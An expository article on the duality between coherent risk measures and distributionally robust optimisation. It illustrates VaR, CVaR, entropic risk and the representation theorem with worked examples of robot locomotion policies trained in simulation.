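# Coherent risk measures and distributional robustness: the duality and its tests in learned policies

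## Background: simulators, policies and two kinds of caution

Coherent risk measures and distributionally robust optimisation are two mathematical tools for choosing between actions whose costs are uncertain. A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into a single number, generally above the average, so that a small chance of disaster counts for more than it does in an average. A coherent risk measure is one that satisfies four particular conditions. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) addresses doubt about the probabilities themselves. It considers a set of probability distributions, calculates each action's average cost under the distribution in the set that is worst for that action, and selects the action with the lowest result.

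The theory of coherent risk measures comes from finance, where banks use them to decide how much capital to hold against losses. Engineers who train robots in simulation have since adopted both these measures and distributional robustness, because a simulator provides plenty of probabilities, but they may not match those in the real world.

### A robot trained in simulation

A policy is a rule that chooses an action from what a machine has observed. For a walking robot, it is now often a neural network that receives joint angles, joint speeds and the tilt of the body and outputs motor commands. Engineers seldom train such a network from scratch on the robot itself, because a half-trained policy falls often and hardware is expensive. Instead, they use a simulator, a program that computes the robot's next state from its present state and action. Falls in simulation damage no hardware, and current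 simulators run thousands of robots at once.

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in s′ from s after action a. The next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. The total cost of a run is

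Z = c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. Chance enters at the transitions, so Z is a random variable. Reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods behind most such policies, ordinarily looks for the policy π with the lowest average total cost, E_P[Z^π]. The subscript P stands for the probabilities that the simulator supplies, the nominal distribution. Outcomes are costs throughout, so high is bad; much of the robotics literature counts rewards instead, and a reward of 7 is simply a cost of −7.

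The robot can easily be heavier when it leaves the simulator than the body it trained on. In *CLF-RL* (2025), a paper on training walking robots, the laptop that ran the policy added 0.616 kg to the torso. The same motor command then moves the body less, so the true transition probabilities are no longer P. Such a difference between the simulator's dynamics and the dynamics where the robot works is called simulator misspecification.

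To isolate the effect of mass, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained separate policies for a simulated one-legged hopper with torso masses of 3, 6 and 9, then tested each policy over a range of masses. The policies were unstable at masses only slightly different from those used in training, and the hopper fell over when moving forward.

Results on physical robots are more mixed. The baseline policy in *CLF-RL* drifted off the walking course and hit a table under the heavier of its test loads, although researchers promoting another method may not have tuned the baseline as carefully as they could. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), a policy for the humanoid robot Digit consistently fell when commanded to walk backwards, and the researchers could not find simulator settings that reproduced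 the fall. By contrast, *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a robot that trained with loads of up to 3 kg and still kept a proper gait with 5 kg. Unlike the hopper, it had trained with a range of loads. But policies trained over a fixed range of conditions can still fail badly when the mismatch is large, or become so conservative that they do their task poorly, as Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Domain Randomization*.

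Minimising the average simulated cost tends to select policies whose performance the simulator overestimates. Training searches a huge number of policies for the one that scores best in the simulator, and some motions score well only because the simulator is wrong. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many such errors: simulated bodies are perfectly rigid, contact between foot and floor follows simplified formulas, and the simulated battery's voltage rarely sags. Better measurement helps but cannot remove every error, since some physical properties are hard to measure and change with time.

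Aljalbout and colleagues separate the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, from the performance gap, which in terms of costs is |E_P[Z^π] − E_R[Z^π]|, with R for the real probabilities. On their account nobody needs to close the reality gap completely, because a sufficiently robust policy can transfer in spite of it. (A small performance gap is not enough by itself, of course. A policy that falls at the first step in both environments has no gap at all.)

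### Two remedies

Suppose a policy with a fast gait produces five equally likely runs in the simulator, with total costs of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The run that costs 10 ends in a fall. The average cost is 3.2. A slower gait costs 4 in every run and never leads to a fall. Minimising the average cost selects the fast gait.

An engineer may accept the simulator's probabilities and still dislike that choice, because one run in five ends in a fall and four good runs offset it in the average. Instead of E_P[Z], she minimises ρ(Z), where ρ is a risk measure that weighs bad outcomes more heavily. She still relies entirely on the simulator for how often the robot falls.

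Her colleague has no quarrel with averages but doubts the probabilities, since the real robot will be heavier than the simulated one and will probably fall more often. He writes down an ambiguity set 𝒰, the set of distributions he wants to guard against, and solves

min over π of [ max over Q in 𝒰 of E_Q[Z^π] ].

Suppose his set contains the simulator's distribution P and one other, in which the fall has probability 0.4 and each of the four remaining runs has probability 0.15. Under the second distribution, the fast gait has an average cost of 0.4 × 10 + 0.15 × (0 + 1 + 2 + 3) = 4.9. The slow gait's average cost is still 4, so he picks the slow gait. If the set contained only P, he would use the ordinary average and pick the fast gait.

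Both remedies can go too far. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) put the plain average at one end of a scale and the worst possible outcome at the other, and observe that a self-driving car designed around the worst outcome would never drive. A great many risk measures fall between the two ends. Some are quite unreasonable, and the axioms of coherence rule those out.

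### The four axioms of coherence

Majumdar and Pavone explain the axioms with an imaginary licensing agency. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit a sum of money ρ(Z) large enough to satisfy the agency that the owner can pay for whatever the robot does. Let Z and Z′ be two uncertain costs, both in money. A risk measure ρ is coherent if it has these properties:

1. Monotonicity: if Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). A robot that never costs more than another, whatever the weather, should not need the larger deposit.
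2. Translation invariance: ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c for every constant c. A fee that the owner is certain to pay raises the deposit by exactly that fee.
3. Positive homogeneity: ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for every β ≥ 0. Counting in cents instead of euros changes the figure and leaves the risk alone.
4. Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Two robots together need no more than two separate deposits, since a good day for one can offset a bad day for the other.

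Positive homogeneity and subadditivity together make ρ convex, so the risk of a mixture λZ + (1 − λ)Z′ never exceeds the same mixture of the two risks. Some theorists require only convexity, because doubling a large position may more than double the danger. In robotics, subadditivity is perhaps the easier axiom to doubt. Majumdar and Pavone themselves describe a humanoid that incurs one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from a target. It cannot perform one task without the other, so it is unclear what two separate deposits would mean.

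The axioms look mild, yet two popular measures break them. Value at risk, or VaR, is the lowest threshold that the cost exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α(Z) = min{ z : P(Z > z) ≤ α }.

Here α is the share of worst outcomes that counts. Many texts in finance quote the complement, so that their 95% level is α = 0.05. Take five equally likely outcomes and two robots, each of which falls in a different one, at a cost of 10:

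| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 | Outcome 5 | VaR at α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each robot alone falls with probability 0.2, which is below the 0.3 cutoff, so its VaR is 0. When both operate, the probability of a fall is 0.4 and VaR rises to 10, but subadditivity would require it to be at most 0 + 0.

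VaR also does not measure how bad the outcomes beyond its threshold are. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers, each with three possible costs that have probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first controller's costs are 1, 2 and 3, and the second's are 1, 1.99 and ten billion. At α = 0.3 the VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimised VaR would choose the second despite its 20% chance of a cost of ten billion.

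Mean plus standard deviation satisfies subadditivity and fails monotonicity. Four equally likely outcomes are enough to show it:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 | Mean | Standard deviation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.50 | 1.12 | 3.62 |
| Controller B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.75 | 0.83 | 3.58 |

Controller A has a lower cost than controller B in one outcome and the same cost in the rest, but it gets the worse score because the standard deviation counts an unusually low cost as risk. Majumdar and Pavone use the same costs to argue against mean plus variance, a common choice in robotics, which gives 3.75 for A and 3.44 for B.

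### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes in the whole of the tail where VaR only marks its edge. It is the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes. For the fast gait at α = 0.4, the worst two runs out of five count, and

CVaR₀.₄(Z) = (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5,

against an average of 3.2 and a VaR of 2. An engineer who trusts the simulator completely but minimises this measure will also choose the slow gait, whose CVaR is 4.

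Sometimes α cuts through the middle of an outcome, and then only part of that outcome counts. At α = 0.3 the fall enters with its full probability of 0.2 and the run that cost 3 enters with half of its own, which gives (0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 3)/0.3, or about 7.67. The formal definition handles this by averaging VaR over every level up to α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_τ(Z) dτ.

At α = 1, CVaR is the plain average. As α shrinks, CVaR rises towards the worst case, which it reaches at α = 0.2 for the fast gait. CVaR satisfies all four axioms. At α = 0.3, the two robots in the table above each have a CVaR of about 6.67 alone, and the pair has a CVaR of 10, which is below the sum of 13.33.

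The axioms and the word "coherent" come from Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, who used them to examine the rules that regulators and exchanges then applied to financial risk. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit that paper with starting the axiomatic theory. CVaR became practical to optimise a year later, when Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, published a method that finds VaR and minimises CVaR in one calculation. It rests on the identity

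CVaR_α(Z) = min over t of { t + (1/α) E_P[max(Z − t, 0)] }.

The smallest t that attains the minimum is the VaR. For the fast gait at α = 0.4, setting t = 2 leaves excesses of 1 and 8. The excess averages 1.8 over all five runs, and 2 + 1.8/0.4 is again 6.5. The calculation often reduces to linear programming, which makes it practical for portfolios with many instruments. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its market risk guidelines in 2014.

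Caution about outcomes and caution about probabilities are equivalent when the number of possible outcomes is finite. In that case, every coherent risk measure equals the highest average loss over some fixed set of probability distributions, and every such highest average is a coherent risk measure.

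## Why every coherent risk measure is a worst-case average

### The theorem for finitely many outcomes

Suppose that a run can end in n different ways. An uncertain cost Z is then a list of n numbers, one for each outcome, and a probability distribution Q is a list of n non-negative weights that add up to 1. The average cost under Q is E_Q[Z] = Q(1)Z(1) + … + Q(n)Z(n). The representation theorem states that ρ is coherent if and only if

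ρ(Z) = max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[Z] for every cost Z,

where 𝒬 is a non-empty, closed and convex set of distributions. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, and a closed set contains its own boundary. The set 𝒬 is the risk envelope of ρ. Artzner and colleagues proved the theorem in the paper that introduced the axioms.

With only two outcomes, the proof takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose a robot's cost Z is a if it stays upright and b if it falls. Let F be the cost that is 1 after a fall and 0 otherwise, so that Z = a + (b − a)F. If b ≥ a, translation invariance and positive homogeneity give ρ(Z) = a + (b − a)ρ(F), which is the average cost when the robot falls with probability ρ(F). If b < a, the same axioms give the average cost for a fall probability of −ρ(−F). Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1 by monotonicity, and subadditivity gives 0 = ρ(F − F) ≤ ρ(F) + ρ(−F), so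 −ρ(−F) ≤ ρ(F). A coherent risk measure on two outcomes is therefore the highest average cost over the fall probabilities from −ρ(−F) to ρ(F).

### From the set to the axioms

For any number of outcomes, one direction is easy. Take a non-empty closed set 𝒬 of distributions, define ρ(Z) as the highest average over it, and check the axioms in turn:

1. Monotonicity: if Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then E_Q[Z] ≤ E_Q[Z′] for each Q, because the weights are non-negative. The highest average keeps that order.
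2. Translation invariance: the weights add up to 1, so a sure fee c raises every average by c, and the highest one with them.
3. Positive homogeneity: multiplying the cost by β ≥ 0 multiplies every average by β, and the same Q remains the worst.
4. Subadditivity: let Q be the worst distribution for Z + Z′. Then ρ(Z + Z′) = E_Q[Z] + E_Q[Z′], and neither term can exceed the highest average for that cost alone.

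The fourth step means that an adversary who must pick one distribution for both robots can do no more damage than two adversaries who each pick one for a single robot. It also shows that no ambiguity set produces VaR. If each robot's average cost is at most 0 under every distribution in the set, the average of their total cost is too, but in the earlier table VaR rose from 0 for each robot to 10 for the pair.

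### From the axioms to the set

The proof of the other direction uses a fact about convex sets. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, prove this direction for a wider class of measures, and the argument is shorter for coherent ones. It starts from the acceptance set A, which contains every cost Z with ρ(Z) ≤ 0. In the licensing agency example, these are the costs of the robots that need no deposit. A is convex because ρ is. It is also a cone, meaning that if Z belongs to A, so does βZ for every β ≥ 0. A is closed because ρ is continuous. If two costs differ by at most d in every outcome, monotonicity and translation invariance imply that their risks also differ by at most d.

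Let 𝒬 be the set of distributions Q that satisfy E_Q[Z] ≤ ρ(Z) for all Z. Each of these inequalities is linear in Q, so 𝒬 is closed and convex. By construction, no distribution in 𝒬 gives a cost Y an average above ρ(Y). We still have to find, for each Y, a distribution in 𝒬 under which the average of Y equals ρ(Y).

1. Take any number m below ρ(Y). Translation invariance gives ρ(Y − m) = ρ(Y) − m > 0, so Y − m lies outside A.
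2. A flat surface, or hyperplane, separates any point from a closed convex set that does not contain it. So there are weights q(1), …, q(n), not all zero, whose weighted sum is strictly larger at Y − m than anywhere in A.
3. That weighted sum cannot be positive anywhere in A. If it were, multiplying the cost by a large enough β would stay inside the cone and overtake the value at Y − m. Since A contains the zero cost, the sum at Y − m must be positive.
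4. By monotonicity, A contains the cost that is −1 in outcome i and 0 elsewhere. Its weighted sum is −q(i), so q(i) cannot be negative. Dividing all the weights by their total turns them into a distribution Q.
5. For any cost Z, the cost Z − ρ(Z) belongs to A, so E_Q[Z] ≤ ρ(Z). Hence Q belongs to 𝒬, and by step 3, E_Q[Y] > m.

Since m can be arbitrarily close to ρ(Y), so can the averages over 𝒬. A continuous function reaches its maximum on a closed and bounded set, so the average under some Q in 𝒬 equals ρ(Y).

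A second proof shows more clearly what each axiom contributes. The lecture notes *Risk measures and robust optimization problems* (2006) use the conjugate of ρ, which assigns to any list of weights q, whether or not it is a distribution, the number

ρ*(q) = sup over Z of { q(1)Z(1) + … + q(n)Z(n) − ρ(Z) }.

Subadditivity and positive homogeneity make ρ convex, so by a general theorem of convex analysis, ρ(Z) is the highest value, over all q, of the weighted sum minus the conjugate ρ*(q). Weights with an infinite conjugate therefore do not affect ρ(Z). The conjugate is itself the supremum, over all Z, of the weighted sum minus ρ(Z). By translation invariance, a constant cost c contributes c(q(1) + … + q(n) − 1) to this difference, which grows without limit unless the weights add up to 1. A large negative cost in a single outcome does the same if that outcome's weight is negative, because ρ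 is monotone. Under positive homogeneity, multiplying Z by β > 0 multiplies the difference by β, so its supremum can only be 0 or infinity. The weights with conjugate 0 form 𝒬, and ρ(Z) is the maximum weighted sum over 𝒬.

Mean plus standard deviation satisfies every axiom except monotonicity, so it too is the highest weighted sum over a set of weights that add up to 1, but some of these weights can be negative. For controller A in the earlier example, with equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the worst weights are about −0.085, 0.138, 0.362 and 0.585, which give the same score as before, 3.62. Because the lowest cost has a negative weight, raising it lowers the score, which is why controller B scored better.

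### How many sets give the same measure

Each coherent risk measure has exactly one closed convex envelope. If a distribution lies outside a closed convex set 𝒬, a hyperplane separates the two, and the hyperplane's weights define a cost whose average under that distribution exceeds its highest average over 𝒬. Adding the distribution to 𝒬 would raise that cost's score and so change the risk measure.

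A set that is not convex can give the same risk measure as a convex one. An average is linear in Q, so its maximum over a line segment between two distributions falls at one of the ends. The engineer's colleague, who wrote down a set with only the simulator's P and one alternative, would have got the same scores from the whole segment between them. Two ambiguity sets give the same risk measure exactly when they have the same closed convex hull, where the closed convex hull of a set is the smallest closed convex set that contains it. An engineer who takes the worst case over five simulators therefore also covers every scheme that draws one of the five at random for each run. *Pricing with coherent risk* uses the name "determining set" for the largest set that represents a given measure.

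The envelope's uniqueness depends on ρ being defined for every possible cost. A robot's cost is often a weighted sum a₁X₁ + … + a_kX_k of a few fixed penalties, such as those for energy and tilt. For such sums, each Q in the envelope affects the risk only through its list of average penalties (E_Q[X₁], …, E_Q[X_k]), and *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) describes the envelope through the set of these lists. Two very different envelopes can have the same set of lists, and they then give the same risk for every choice of weights.

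### Infinitely many outcomes

Friction and joint angles vary continuously, so a realistic simulator has infinitely many outcomes. A natural requirement is then that two costs have the same risk if they differ only on an event of probability zero under P. This restricts the envelope to distributions Q that are absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that Q(B) = 0 for every event B with P(B) = 0. To see why, consider a cost of 1 on such an event B and 0 elsewhere. It equals zero with probability 1 under P, so its risk is 0. Its average under Q is Q(B), which cannot exceed its risk, so Q(B) = 0. Each Q therefore has a density ratio dQ/dP, which gives how many times more likely each outcome is under Q than under P. This restriction is serious for robotics. If the simulated floor never gives way, no distribution in the envelope includes a floor that does, so even a very cautious risk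 measure applied to simulated costs will not prepare the robot for one.

The four axioms no longer suffice in this setting. Suppose the outcomes are the positive integers, all with positive probability under P, and let ρ(Z) be the upper limit of Z(k) as k grows. This ρ is coherent, but it assigns a risk of 0 to a cost that occurs in a single outcome. Any distribution in its envelope would therefore have to give every outcome probability 0, but the probabilities must sum to 1. Representing such a measure requires "finitely additive" probabilities, for which the chances of infinitely many separate outcomes need not add up to the chance of their union. *Coherent estimation of risk measures* (2025) states the theorem in that form, with a convex set over which the maximum always exists.

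Mathematicians recover ordinary distributions by adding a continuity condition, the Fatou property. It requires that if bounded costs Z₁, Z₂, … converge to Z in probability, ρ(Z) is at most the lower limit of their risks. The upper-limit measure violates this condition. A cost of 1 in the first k outcomes has risk 0 for every k, but the limit, a cost of 1 everywhere, has risk 1. *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces* (Delbaen, 2000) extended coherent measures beyond the finite case, and Föllmer and Schied show that the Fatou property holds exactly when ordinary distributions can represent the measure. For unbounded costs, *Shortfall Deviation Risk* (2015) gives a version in which costs need a finite p-th moment and density ratios a finite q-th moment, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

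Even then, the worst distribution may not exist. Suppose Z is uniform between 0 and 1 and ρ gives the largest possible value of Z. Then ρ(Z) = 1, but every distribution with a density gives Z an average below 1. The maximum in the theorem becomes a supremum, which the averages approach but never reach.

### Penalties instead of a hard boundary

A coherent measure treats all the distributions in its envelope as equally serious and ignores the rest. Föllmer and Schied relax this by dropping positive homogeneity, because large positions can be hard to sell. A convex risk measure has to be monotone, translation-invariant and convex, and their theorem for finitely many outcomes gives it the form

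ρ(Z) = max over Q of { E_Q[Z] − κ(Q) },

where Q now ranges over all distributions and the penalty κ(Q) is a number or infinity. The adversary may pick any distribution but has to pay for it. The smallest penalty that works is the conjugate from the proof above, which also equals the highest average under Q of any acceptable cost. The measure is coherent exactly when this smallest penalty takes no values other than 0 and infinity.

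The standard example is the entropic risk measure,

ρ_θ(Z) = (1/θ) log E_P[e^(θZ)], with θ > 0.

Its penalty is KL(Q‖P)/θ, where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under Q of log(dQ/dP). It is 0 when Q = P and grows as Q moves away. To see why, let Q* be the distribution that multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(θZ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Substituting the definitions gives

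E_Q[Z] − KL(Q‖P)/θ = ρ_θ(Z) − KL(Q‖Q*)/θ.

The last term is never negative and is zero only at Q = Q*, so Q* is the adversary's best choice and ρ_θ(Z) is the maximum.

With θ = 0.1 and equally likely costs of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 for the fast gait, the adversary raises the probability of the fall from 0.2 to about 0.37. The average cost becomes 4.70, the penalty is 0.79, and the score is 3.91, just below the slow gait's sure cost of 4. If every cost is doubled, the adversary raises the fall probability to about 0.57, and the fast gait scores 9.50 against 8 for the slow one. Changing only the scale has reversed the ranking. This cannot happen with a coherent measure, because doubling the costs does not change its worst distribution. Anyone who uses the entropic measure on a robot's cost therefore has to readjust θ whenever the cost function is rescaled.

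Other penalties arise from limits on shortfall. Suppose an agency accepts a cost if E_P[½ max(Z, 0)²] ≤ x₀, so that large overruns count much more than small ones. Föllmer and Schied's general formula then gives κ(Q) = √(2x₀) · √(E_P[(dQ/dP)²]). The adversary's penalty is large when the density ratios of its chosen distribution are very uneven, and the way the agency counts overruns determines how that unevenness is measured.

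### Minimising risk as a game

Let Z^x be the cost of a decision x. By the theorem, minimising ρ(Z^x) over x is the same as distributionally robust optimisation with the envelope as the ambiguity set. When x is a policy, the outcomes have to be the random numbers and physical parameters that the simulator draws, so that the policy affects the cost of each outcome but not its probability. *A Uniform-grid Discretization Algorithm for Stochastic Control with Risk Constraints* (2015) identifies the envelope with the set of slopes of ρ at zero cost. At any other cost, the slopes are the worst distributions for that cost. If there is only one, an engineer can hold it fixed and improve the decision by following the gradient of the average cost under it.

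It is sometimes easier to let the adversary commit first and solve max over Q of [ min over x of E_Q[Z^x] ]. The resulting value can be lower than when the decision-maker commits first, but never higher, because the decision-maker now sees Q before choosing. Suppose a robot must use one of two corridors, one wet and one dry. The wet corridor carries a loss of 10 and the dry one carries none, and the probability that the left corridor is the wet one lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If the robot commits first, its worst-case average loss is 7 whichever corridor it chooses. If the adversary commits first, its best choice is a probability of 0.5, which gives the robot an average loss of 5.

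The robot can close the gap by tossing a fair coin to choose its corridor, which makes its average cost 5 under every distribution in the set. This is an instance of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 and Maurice Sion later generalised. The two orders give the same value if the decisions form a convex set, each outcome's cost is a continuous convex function of the decision, and 𝒬 is closed, bounded and convex. Convexity of 𝒬 matters here, although it made no difference to the risk measure. If the adversary can choose only 0.3 or 0.7 and must move first, the robot's average cost falls to 3.

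The coin works only because the adversary cannot influence it and the calculation averages over its result. CVaR at α = 5/7, with both corridors equally likely to be wet under P, has exactly the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 as its envelope, but it still gives 7 when applied to the final cost of the robot with the coin. That robot still ends up in the wet corridor half the time, and CVaR treats a high cost caused by the coin like any other high cost.

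When the exchange is valid and both sides have an optimal choice, the robust decision is also optimal for the ordinary average under one particular pessimistic distribution. Training only on that distribution may not produce the robust decision, however. In the corridor example, the left corridor, the right corridor and the coin all have an expected cost of 5 at a probability of 0.5, so training gives no reason to prefer the coin, even though either fixed corridor has a worst case of 7. For neural networks, the minimax theorem also does not apply directly to the weights, because the cost is not a convex function of them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) extends the view of robust decisions as a two-player game to successive decisions, which requires further conditions.

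### The same theorem in statistics, betting and economics

Robust statistics arrived at worst-case averages before finance did. Föllmer and Schied credit the statistician Peter Huber with the finite case "in a different context". Huber worked on robust statistics, which studies estimates that remain usable when some of the data are wrong. He allowed a small share of the observations to come from an arbitrary distribution and looked for procedures with the best worst-case performance over all the resulting distributions. He began with this set of distributions because of concerns about recording errors, and the axioms described the properties that its worst-case averages shared.

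The theory of imprecise probabilities, which Peter Walley developed at length, starts from prices. An agent's lower prevision for a gamble is the highest price at which she would buy it, and her upper prevision is the lowest price at which she would sell it. An agent with exact probabilities has one price for both. Walley's coherence condition rules out prices that contradict each other, and his upper envelope theorem states that an upper prevision is coherent exactly when it is the highest average over some set of precise probabilities. Pelessoni and Vicig (2001), in *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions*, show that a coherent risk measure is a special case of a coherent upper prevision, where ρ(Z) is the lowest payment for which the agent would take on the cost Z. Their version needs no nominal distribution and applies to any collection of costs, even one that does not contain all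 sums and multiples of its members.

They also show that VaR can fail the much weaker test of avoiding a sure loss. In the earlier example with five equally likely outcomes, let five robots each fall in a different outcome, at a cost of 10. At α = 0.3, each robot has a VaR of 0, so an insurer who charged VaR would cover all five for nothing. Exactly one robot falls in every outcome, so the insurer is certain to pay 10.

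Economists reached the representation through preferences. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, considered an agent who ranks acts, meaning plans whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. Their certainty-independence axiom requires that mixing two acts in the same proportion with the same sure result never changes which of them the agent prefers. Their uncertainty aversion axiom requires that if she is indifferent between two acts, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Together with standard conditions, these two axioms imply that she chooses the act with the highest minimum expected utility over a closed convex set of priors, and the set is unique unless she is indifferent between all acts. If utility is the negative of cost, the minimum expected utility is minus the maximum average cost. Certainty-independence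 then corresponds to translation invariance and positive homogeneity, and uncertainty aversion corresponds to subadditivity.

### Is dislike of bad outcomes the same as distrust of probabilities?

At a fixed P, there is a good case that aversion to risk and distrust of the model are the same attitude. Suppose one engineer minimises CVaR because she hates falls, and a colleague minimises the worst average over CVaR's envelope because he doubts the simulator. They assign the same number to every policy, so they rank policies the same way and would pay the same amount for any improvement. If attitudes are just dispositions to choose, the two engineers share one attitude and describe it differently. Economics offers some support for a common root. *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging* (Dean and Ortoleva, 2012) proposes a single axiom, a preference for hedging, that covers both aversion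 to unknown probabilities and the attraction of certainty when the odds are known.

The case against using a single probability distribution begins with an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people are indifferent between betting on red and on black within either urn, but strictly prefer betting on the known urn. No single probability fits this pattern, because indifference between the colours in the unknown urn implies a probability of one half, the same as in the known urn. The pattern does fit a set of distributions if people judge each bet by its highest average loss over the set. Suppose a losing bet costs 10, a winning bet costs nothing, and the chance of red in the unknown urn lies anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Either bet on that urn then has a worst-case average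 loss of 6, compared with 5 for the known urn.

An engineer who uses CVaR cannot behave in this way. Her score is law-invariant, meaning it depends only on the distribution of the cost under P. If P gives red a probability of one half in both urns, all four bets cost 10 with probability one half, and at α = 0.8 each scores 6.25. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) notes that all the coherent measures in common use are law-invariant. Economists call an agent "probabilistically sophisticated" if one probability distribution governs all her choices in this sense, an idea that *Disappointment concordance and duet expectiles* (2024) traces to Mark Machina and David Schmeidler. Such an agent can be extremely cautious and still treat known and unknown odds alike. Her envelope even includes distributions in which the known urn yields red with a probability of 0.625, and since nobody doubts how many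 red balls that urn contains, it would be odd to call this distrust.

*Asymptotic Analysis of Risk Premia Under Linear Risk Sharing with Law-Invariant Risk Measures* (2021) explains that law invariance also restricts the envelope, which must itself be law-invariant. With equally likely outcomes, this means that if Q belongs to the envelope, so does every distribution that assigns the same weights to the outcomes in a different order. Real doubts about a simulator seldom have this symmetry. The colleague's original set, whose one alternative to P made the fifth outcome, the fall, twice as likely, gave the fast gait a score of 4.9. Swapping the costs of the first and fifth outcomes leaves the cost's distribution under P unchanged but lowers its worst-case average to 3.2, because his set does not make the first outcome more likely. His measure is coherent, but no law-invariant measure can reproduce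 it, because it depends on which outcome carries which cost.

So the theorem covers both attitudes, though they remain distinct. Law-invariant measures suit an agent who accepts P, while other coherent measures can express doubts about particular events. *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (2024) proposes a middle option that requires law invariance only for events whose probabilities are not in question. An agent using such a measure could evaluate bets on the known urn by its odds and bets on the unknown urn by a set of probability distributions.

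The distinction between risk aversion and ambiguity aversion depends in part on what counts as neutral towards ambiguity. The engineer who uses CVaR is purely risk-averse if every probabilistically sophisticated agent counts as neutral, but she is also ambiguity-averse if only agents who minimise a plain average do. Epstein (1999) argued that a definition of uncertainty aversion should apply to a large class of preferences and not rely on axioms unrelated to it. By that standard, a worst-case representation of someone's choices is weak evidence of what she believes. Gilboa and Schmeidler's model can represent the two attitudes separately, since the curvature of the utility function can express dislike of risk with known odds while the set of priors expresses doubt about the odds. A coherent risk measure does not transform costs with a utility function, so the set has to represent all the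 caution, whatever its source.

The two engineers differ most clearly in how they respond to new evidence. Suppose both start with a score of 6.5 for the fast gait, hers from CVaR at α = 0.4 and his from the same envelope used as an ambiguity set. Both choose the slow gait, which scores 4. They then run the fast gait 10,000 times on the real robot, and each of the five outcomes occurs about 2,000 times, as the simulator predicted. He no longer needs to guard against distributions that the data exclude, so his set shrinks towards P, his score falls to about 3.2, and he switches to the fast gait. Her score stays at 6.5 because she dislikes the falls themselves, and the tests confirmed that one run in five ends in a fall. An engineer should therefore raise a small α as the simulator improves if it was chosen to allow for simulator errors, but not if it was chosen because falls are expensive.

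## The distributions that each risk measure guards against

The representation theorem guarantees that every coherent risk measure has an envelope, but does not specify which distributions the envelope contains. An engineer who minimises CVaR at α = 0.4 has in effect chosen a set of pessimistic simulators, and she may want to know whether the set includes one in which the robot falls twice as often. The fast gait is again the test case. Its five equally likely runs have costs of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, with an average of 3.2.

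### CVaR caps the density ratio

The envelope of CVaR at level α contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it is under P. To prove this, let p(i) be the probability of outcome i under P and z(i) its cost. An adversary confined to that set solves a linear program:

maximise q(1)z(1) + … + q(n)z(n), subject to q(1) + … + q(n) = 1 and 0 ≤ q(i) ≤ p(i)/α.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one variable for each constraint of the original, and the two have the same optimal value if the original has one. Here the dual has a variable t for the condition that the probabilities add up to 1 and a variable u(i) for each cap:

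minimise t + (1/α)[p(1)u(1) + … + p(n)u(n)], subject to u(i) ≥ z(i) − t and u(i) ≥ 0.

The best u(i) is the smallest allowed, max(z(i) − t, 0). The problem then reduces to minimising t + (1/α) E_P[max(Z − t, 0)] over t, which is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR.

The adversary's problem is easy to solve by hand. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) describes a greedy method that gives the worst outcome as much probability as the cap allows, then the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. For the fast gait at α = 0.4, the cap is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The runs with costs of 10 and 3 each receive 0.5, which is 2.5 times their original probability, and the average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5, as before.

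So the engineer is covered if the real robot falls in 40% of runs instead of 20%, provided that no other outcome becomes more than 2.5 times as likely. She is not covered if it falls in 60% of runs. Because the cap is a ratio, it also gives little protection against rare failures. If a broken leg has a probability of 0.001 in the simulator, the adversary can raise it to only 0.0025.

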